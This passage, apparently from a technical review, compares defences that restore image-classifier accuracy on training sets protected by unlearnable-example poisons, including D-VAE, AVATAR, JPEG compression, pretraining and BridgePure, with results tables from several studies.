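Here φ gives the features of an image in a network trained on ordinary photographs. The two penalties discourage distortions that destroy the picture. Each distortion applies three operations in a row. During the search, each of the three steps uses a weighted average of the results of all the operations, so the researchers can improve the weights by following the gradient. When training the final network, they draw one operation for each step, with probabilities based on those weights.

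With the learned distortions alone, accuracy on clean test images stayed near 25%. Dang and colleagues therefore added UEraser's rule of training on the hardest of several versions of each image for the first 50 epochs. UEraser-Lite does well without this rule, which suggests that selecting the hardest version matters more when the pool of augmentations is less effective.

With the rule added, the gradient search reached 80.0% on EM, compared with 77.29% for random sampling from the same pool. On two other networks, the methods differed by less than 0.2 points. On NTGA, using new distortions learned for that poison, the search beat random sampling by 5.6 points on a ResNet-18 and 16.8 on a MobileNet-V2.

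Distortions learned on EM often transfer badly to other poisons. On AR images they gave 22.10% accuracy, compared with 48.01% for random sampling and 89.36% for UEraser. On NTGA they gave 54.95%, compared with 80.28% for random sampling.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the distortions transfer better between poisons with similar linear separability, because accuracy on TAP was 80.0%, as high as on EM. This is weak evidence, because the ResNet-18 results on TAP are identical to those on EM for both learned and random distortions, which may be a copying error. NTGA noise, like EM noise, is almost perfectly linearly separable, yet the distortions transferred poorly to it.

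The search gave higher accuracy on clean images, at 95.57% compared with 91.93% for UEraser in the same study. But UEraser's fixed pool did better than the gradient search on all six poisons, including EM, at 83.88%. This is probably because UEraser's pool contains channel shuffling and the plasma transform, which the search's larger pool lacks. Dang and colleagues did not test their search with those two operations.

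## Which defence to choose when the poison is unknown or partial

In tests from 2026, D-VAE, an autoencoder that cleans the images before training, was the best all-round choice for a trainer who did not know the poison. It gave at least 84.86% accuracy on all eight poisons tested and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Image shortcut squeezing (ISS) was nearly as dependable on poisoned images, but lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 points. If a random fifth of the images are clean, however, training without any defence does better than JPEG compression.

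### What counts as defeating a poison

Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 (AT-8) removes nearly all of the effect of error-minimizing (EM) noise, but the model's accuracy is still about 10 points lower than with ordinary training on clean data. Saying that a defence "works" can mean either that it removes the poison's effect or that it restores the original accuracy.

Studies also differ in what they assume the trainer knows. Zhu and colleagues score each poison by the highest accuracy that any defence restores. MI-UE is the strongest poison, at 86.18%, followed by stable error-minimizing noise (SEM) at 88.55%, and the other six exceed 90%. This score suits a poisoner who expects the trainer to find the best defence for each poison. A trainer who doesn't know the poison has to pick one defence in advance, so they need to know the lowest accuracy it might give.

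The table rearranges their CIFAR-10 results this way. The eight poisons are EM, NTGA, AR, REM, SEM, GUE, TUE and MI-UE. LE, like AVATAR, cleans the images with a diffusion model.

| Defence | Clean images (%) | Average over eight poisons (%) | Worst of the eight (%) | Poison with the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 17.0 | 9.95 | MI-UE |
| Mixup | 95.83 | 16.3 | 10.78 | MI-UE |
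| Orthogonal projection | 88.82 | 59.9 | 19.29 | MI-UE |
| UEraser | 93.28 | 82.9 | 67.14 | MI-UE |
| AT-8 | 85.10 | 83.0 | 70.56 | MI-UE |
| ISS | 82.71 | 82.2 | 80.84 | NTGA |
| LE | 92.32 | 87.6 | 84.30 | MI-UE |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 89.2 | 84.86 | MI-UE |
| AVATAR | 89.15 | 86.9 | 85.13 | NTGA |

AVATAR has the best worst-case result, but it is only 0.3 points ahead of D-VAE, which is 4 points better on clean images. Mixup has the second-highest clean accuracy of any defence in the study, behind CutMix, but doesn't protect against any of the eight poisons.

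Knowing the poison would help surprisingly little. A trainer who picked the best defence for each poison would average 90.8%, 1.6 points more than one who always used D-VAE.

The ranking depends heavily on MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed themselves. Without it, the worst result for AT-8 would be 84.10%, ahead of ISS, and the worst for D-VAE would be 86.38%, ahead of AVATAR. UEraser's worst result would still be 69.63%, on REM.

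### How the purifiers work

AVATAR adds random noise to each poisoned image, which masks much of the perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The result resembles the original picture, but the model is unlikely to restore the poison because it was trained only on clean images.

AVATAR and LE both need clean images, which is a serious limitation. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AVATAR's diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained on all 50,000 clean training images. A trainer who had those images and their labels could train on them directly. LE needs only 10,000, but they were the test images, which may have inflated its score. If Zhu and colleagues used the same models, the table overstates how well both methods work.

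D-VAE needs no clean data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, train an encoder that turns each poisoned image x into a short code z and a decoder that rebuilds an image x̂ from the code. They minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ max( KL(z, N(0, I)), k ),

summed over all images. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises codes whose distribution departs from a standard bell curve by more than a target k, which limits how much information the code can carry.

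This limit falls hardest on the features that make a good poison. Suppose a feature has standard deviation σ within each of two equally common classes, and the class averages lie 2δ apart. Let r = δ/σ. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the feature's divergence from a standard bell curve lies between

½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²).

The divergence is at most 0.35 for r = 1, where the classes overlap heavily, and between 1.61 and 2.31 for r = 10, where the feature reveals the label. A tight limit therefore forces the encoder to distort the r = 10 feature while leaving the r = 1 feature mostly unchanged. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this on EM, REM and linearly separable perturbations (LSP). When the autoencoder and JPEG changed the images by similar amounts, the autoencoder's images gave higher accuracy.

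The full method adds a second decoder, which predicts the perturbation from the code and a learned pattern for each class. The trainer fits the whole network to the poisoned data, subtracts the predicted perturbations, and fits the network again to the result. After a second subtraction, the rebuilt images become the training set. On 100 classes of ImageNet, where JPEG often does poorly, Yu, Wang and colleagues report about 75% accuracy, which is about 4 points below clean training. The best earlier defence reached 64%.

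Orthogonal projection, from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, is much simpler. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, which gives one direction in pixel space for each class. The trainer then removes those directions from every image:

x′ = x − QQᵀx,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10 this removes 10 dimensions out of 3,072, so the picture barely changes. It can work only if the poison lies mostly in those directions. In the 2026 tests it reached 86.96% on GUE, but 29.61% on REM and 23.72% on SEM. It also reached 84.69% on autoregressive noise (AR), which a linear classifier mostly cannot sort. The strong augmentation that Yu, Wang and colleagues describe as part of the method may explain that result.

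### OPS and CUDA would change the ranking

The comparison leaves out the one-pixel shortcut (OPS), which AT-8 does not cover. Wang, Lu and colleagues measured 9.60% accuracy on OPS images with adversarial training, no better than guessing. LE fell to 58.60%, while AVATAR reached 87.87% and D-VAE 89.48%. Liu and colleagues measured 82.53% with JPEG. Adding OPS would therefore move adversarial training from the middle of the table to the bottom, but would not change the positions of ISS, D-VAE and AVATAR.

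CUDA, which blurs each class with its own filter, would also lower the worst result for ISS, by almost half, because accuracy with JPEG was only 43.31% on CUDA images in the 2026 tests of DUNE. Neither comparison of the purifiers includes CUDA, so there is no evidence yet that D-VAE or AVATAR can undo a blur. This matters especially for D-VAE, because its theory concerns added noise.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also report less favourable results for D-VAE on poisons with noise limited to 8/255. It scored 83.07% on REM and 83.22% on targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), while AVATAR scored at least 87.87% on all nine poisons in their main CIFAR-10 test. A trainer who already has a diffusion model for similar pictures may therefore prefer AVATAR, despite its lower clean accuracy.

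### When a defence is worth its cost

A worst case ignores how likely a poison is. Suppose that the training set is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned with EM, and let p be the chance that it is poisoned. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary training gave 94.68% on clean images and 21.05% on EM images, and JPEG gave 85.38% and 81.50%. The expected accuracies are

- without a defence: 94.68 − 73.63p
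- with JPEG: 85.38 − 3.88p

JPEG's expected loss on clean data equals its expected gain on poisoned data when the probability of poisoning, p, is 9.30/69.75, or about 13%. Below that, the expected loss is larger. In general, a defence that loses c points on clean data and gains g points on poisoned data is worth using when p exceeds c/(c + g).

| Defence | Study | Cost on clean images (points) | Gain on EM images (points) | Pays when p exceeds (%) |
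|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-8 | Zhu and colleagues | 9.35 | 60.40 | 13.4 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | Liu and colleagues | 9.30 | 60.45 | 13.3 |
| AVATAR | Zhu and colleagues | 5.30 | 62.45 | 7.8 |
| Grayscale | Liu and colleagues | 2.27 | 71.96 | 3.1 |
| UEraser | Zhu and colleagues | 1.17 | 67.24 | 1.7 |
| D-VAE | Zhu and colleagues | 1.16 | 67.25 | 1.7 |

The harm a defence does matters much more than its benefit, because all six defences work against EM. Grayscale's low threshold is misleading when the poison is unknown, because grayscale does nothing against TAP. D-VAE's threshold varies little between poisons and is 1.5% for MI-UE.

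The calculation treats every lost point of accuracy as equally bad. A hospital that could not use a classifier with 21% accuracy might accept the accuracy lost to JPEG even at a much lower risk of poisoning. The table also leaves out computing time, which is a particular disadvantage of AT-8.

A trainer with a few trustworthy labelled images can avoid most of this guesswork by training once without a defence and testing the network on those images before deciding whether to defend at all. On 50 clean test images, the network should get about 47 right if its training data were clean and about 11 if they were EM-poisoned.

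### When some of the images are clean

All of these figures are for datasets in which the poisoner has changed every image. Someone who scrapes photographs from thousands of people will usually collect many unaltered ones. Liu and colleagues tested partial poisoning by poisoning only a random share of CIFAR-10.

| Share poisoned | EM, no defence (%) | EM, grayscale (%) | EM, JPEG (%) | TAP, no defence (%) | TAP, grayscale (%) | TAP, JPEG (%) |
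|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 |
| 40% | 92.62 | 92.52 | 84.96 | 92.75 | 90.73 | 84.86 |
| 60% | 91.07 | 92.23 | 84.86 | 91.27 | 89.26 | 84.98 |
| 80% | 86.63 | 90.96 | 84.93 | 88.42 | 85.93 | 84.51 |
| 90% | 79.57 | 89.69 | 84.40 | 85.98 | 83.18 | 84.36 |
| All | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 |

With 80% of the images poisoned, ordinary training beat JPEG on all eleven poisons in this test, with an average accuracy of 89.0%. At 90%, JPEG was better on only four of the eleven. Most of the drop in ordinary training's accuracy came between 90% and 100%. For TAP, accuracy fell from 85.98% to 8.17% when the last 5,000 clean images were poisoned too.

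The 13% rule therefore applies only when the set is either clean or fully poisoned. If the set is either clean or 90% EM images, JPEG gains 4.8 points on the poisoned set instead of 60, and is worth using only when the probability of poisoning is above 66%. If the poisoned share is 80%, JPEG is never worth using. Grayscale is worth using at that share when the probability of poisoning is above 34%, but only because the poison is EM.

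A shortcut cannot help a network classify images that don't contain it, so the network still has to learn from the actual content of the clean images. The figures suggest that the poisoned images then have little effect, good or bad. With 60% of the images poisoned, accuracy was between 91.07% and 91.80% for eight of the eleven poisons, although they work in very different ways. The other three were TensorClog and HYPO, which are both weak poisons, and REM, whose 94.43% looks too high given the damage it does when every image is poisoned.

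If this reading is right, discarding the poisoned images would help little, because a network trained only on the clean images would score about the same as one trained on everything. When 80% of the images are poisoned with EM, a network trained on the 10,000 clean ones would score about 87%. Grayscale reaches 90.96% because it makes the other 40,000 images useful again. This reading could be tested directly by training a network on only the clean images at each poisoning level and comparing its score with that of a network trained on everything.

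### When one class is fully poisoned

How the clean images are distributed across classes matters as much as their number. When EM was applied to a random 10% of the dataset, overall accuracy was still 94.37%. Liu and colleagues also poisoned the same number of images in a single class, all 5,000 cars, and left the other nine classes clean. The network then recognised only 0.10% of clean test cars.

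Because every car image was poisoned, the network had no clean examples of cars and could learn to label any image containing the noise as a car. A face-recognition system treats each person as a class, so someone who protects every photograph of herself creates a similar situation. If the training data also included older, unprotected photographs of her, her class would be only partly poisoned.

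Seven of the twelve poisons reduced accuracy on cars to 4% or less. Three more left it between 27% and 52%, LSP left it at 67.30%, and AR did no harm. With JPEG compression, accuracy was at least 88% on every poison except ShortcutGen, where it was 78.59%.

Grayscale was much less reliable, giving 48.60% on EM compared with 93.01% overall when EM covered all ten classes. A likely reason is that a network trained on ten kinds of noise has to tell them apart, whereas here any trace that survives grayscale marks the image as a car.

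Overall accuracy would hide most of this. If the other nine classes kept their usual scores, a model that misclassified every car would still average about 85%, almost exactly what JPEG gives on clean data. A trainer who compared only averages might see no reason to use JPEG.

The trainer has to compress all the classes or none. Compressing only a suspicious class, such as cars, would leave traces of compression in every training image of that class and in no others, and the network could use those traces as a new shortcut for identifying the class.

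### Starting from a pretrained network

Many people start training from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which often weakens a poison before they apply any defence. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, and each of the last four columns shows the results with one defence added to the pretrained network.

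| Training data | From scratch (%) | Pretrained (%) | Cutout (%) | CutMix (%) | Mixup (%) | JPEG, quality 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 | 83.25 | 83.06 | 84.14 | 73.95 |
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 | 51.60 | 54.71 | 68.70 | 74.46 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 81.54 | 81.35 | 82.69 | 75.11 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 65.39 | 73.71 | 78.08 | 75.33 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 | 44.68 | 51.53 | 59.44 | 71.00 |
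| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 29.31 | 28.30 | 34.48 | 72.88 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 13.69 | 14.58 | 21.08 | 68.08 |

Pretraining alone almost cancels the effect of TUE and recovers much of the accuracy lost to EM, REM and LSP, but does little against GUE. Mixup raises accuracy by 4 to 11 points on every poison except TUE without lowering it on clean images, so it is more useful here than for most networks trained from scratch. Cutout lowers accuracy on EM by 10 points. JPEG is the only one of the four that keeps accuracy above 65% on every poison, but it again lowers accuracy on clean data by about 10 points.

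The researchers designed their own poison, BAIT, to overcome pretraining. The poisoner trains a pretrained surrogate model on correctly labelled poisoned images, then adjusts each class's noise so that adding it to an image from another class makes the surrogate predict the noise's class. For example, the surrogate must classify a cat with lorry noise as a lorry, so the noise must override the cat features learned in pretraining. The poisoner starts with the wrong classes most easily confused with the correct one and moves on to the least similar.

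For a trainer, JPEG compression at quality 10 largely defeats BAIT, because accuracy on BAIT is then within 6 points of accuracy on clean images with the same compression. Li and colleagues argue that BAIT withstands JPEG because accuracy stays below 28% at quality 20 and above. They discount quality 10 because the compression visibly damages the images, but a trainer doesn't need training images to look good.

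Freezing the early layers can protect the network further. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. With AR noise, freezing the first two of its four blocks gave 79.27% accuracy, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. On EM images, freezing the first two gave 64.93%, compared with 18.47% for a network trained from scratch. Clean accuracy was 90.54%, about 3 points below training from scratch.

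They attribute this to the noise having a larger share of its energy in fine patterns than natural images, whose energy lies mostly in smooth patterns. Pretrained early layers respond weakly to fine patterns, so if those layers are frozen, they pass little of the noise to the layers that can learn. In the early blocks, the features of clean and poisoned images were more than 98% similar.

SSC, a poison proposed in the same paper, adjusts the noise so that the early layers respond to it as they would to a natural image. In the paper's standard test with frozen ImageNet layers, accuracy was 32.96% on SSC and between 46.88% and 66.77% on the seven older poisons. The trainer can counter this by pretraining the early layers to recognise objects more strongly. The strongest version of this pretraining raised accuracy to 80.57% on EM but only 55.29% on SSC.

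The two studies differ on which older poisons survive pretraining. GUE left 23.17% in the first and 55.29% in the second, while REM left 74.46% and 50.42%. Li and colleagues updated every layer at a low learning rate, whereas Wang, Ni and colleagues froze the early layers, which may account for some of the difference. Pretraining is therefore a helpful starting point, but its effect is too unpredictable for it to replace a defence.

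### Purifiers trained on leaked pairs

A trainer with access to the poisoner's tool can do better than any of these general defences. Some protection tools are public, so anyone can run their own clean photographs through them to get pairs of clean and poisoned images. BridgePure trains a diffusion model on such pairs to turn poisoned images back into clean ones. Unlike AVATAR, it starts from the poisoned image at every step, so it can preserve more detail.

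With 500 pairs, Wang, Lu and colleagues reached at least 93.31% accuracy on seven of nine CIFAR-10 poisons, compared with 94.01% for ordinary training on clean data. Accuracy on the other two, REM and TAP, was 84.34% and 86.81%. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was at least 92.91% on all nine. On a set of face photographs of 100 people, EM had reduced accuracy to 1.72%, and 500 pairs restored it to 87.80%, almost the same as clean training.

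The pairs help more than the clean photographs alone. On CIFAR-100, 500 pairs restored more accuracy than adding 4,000 clean images to the poisoned training set. The CIFAR scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the best of four settings for each poison, and a trainer would need clean test images to choose the best setting.

BridgePure also learns to reverse one poison, so it does not solve the problem of an unknown one. The trainer must know which tool the poisoner used, and that tool must alter the trainer's photographs the same way as the poisoner's. LSP and AR begin with random numbers, so if a poisoner draws her own and keeps them private, the trainer would have no matching pairs to learn from. Wang, Lu and colleagues recommend that protection services verify who owns the images before processing them.
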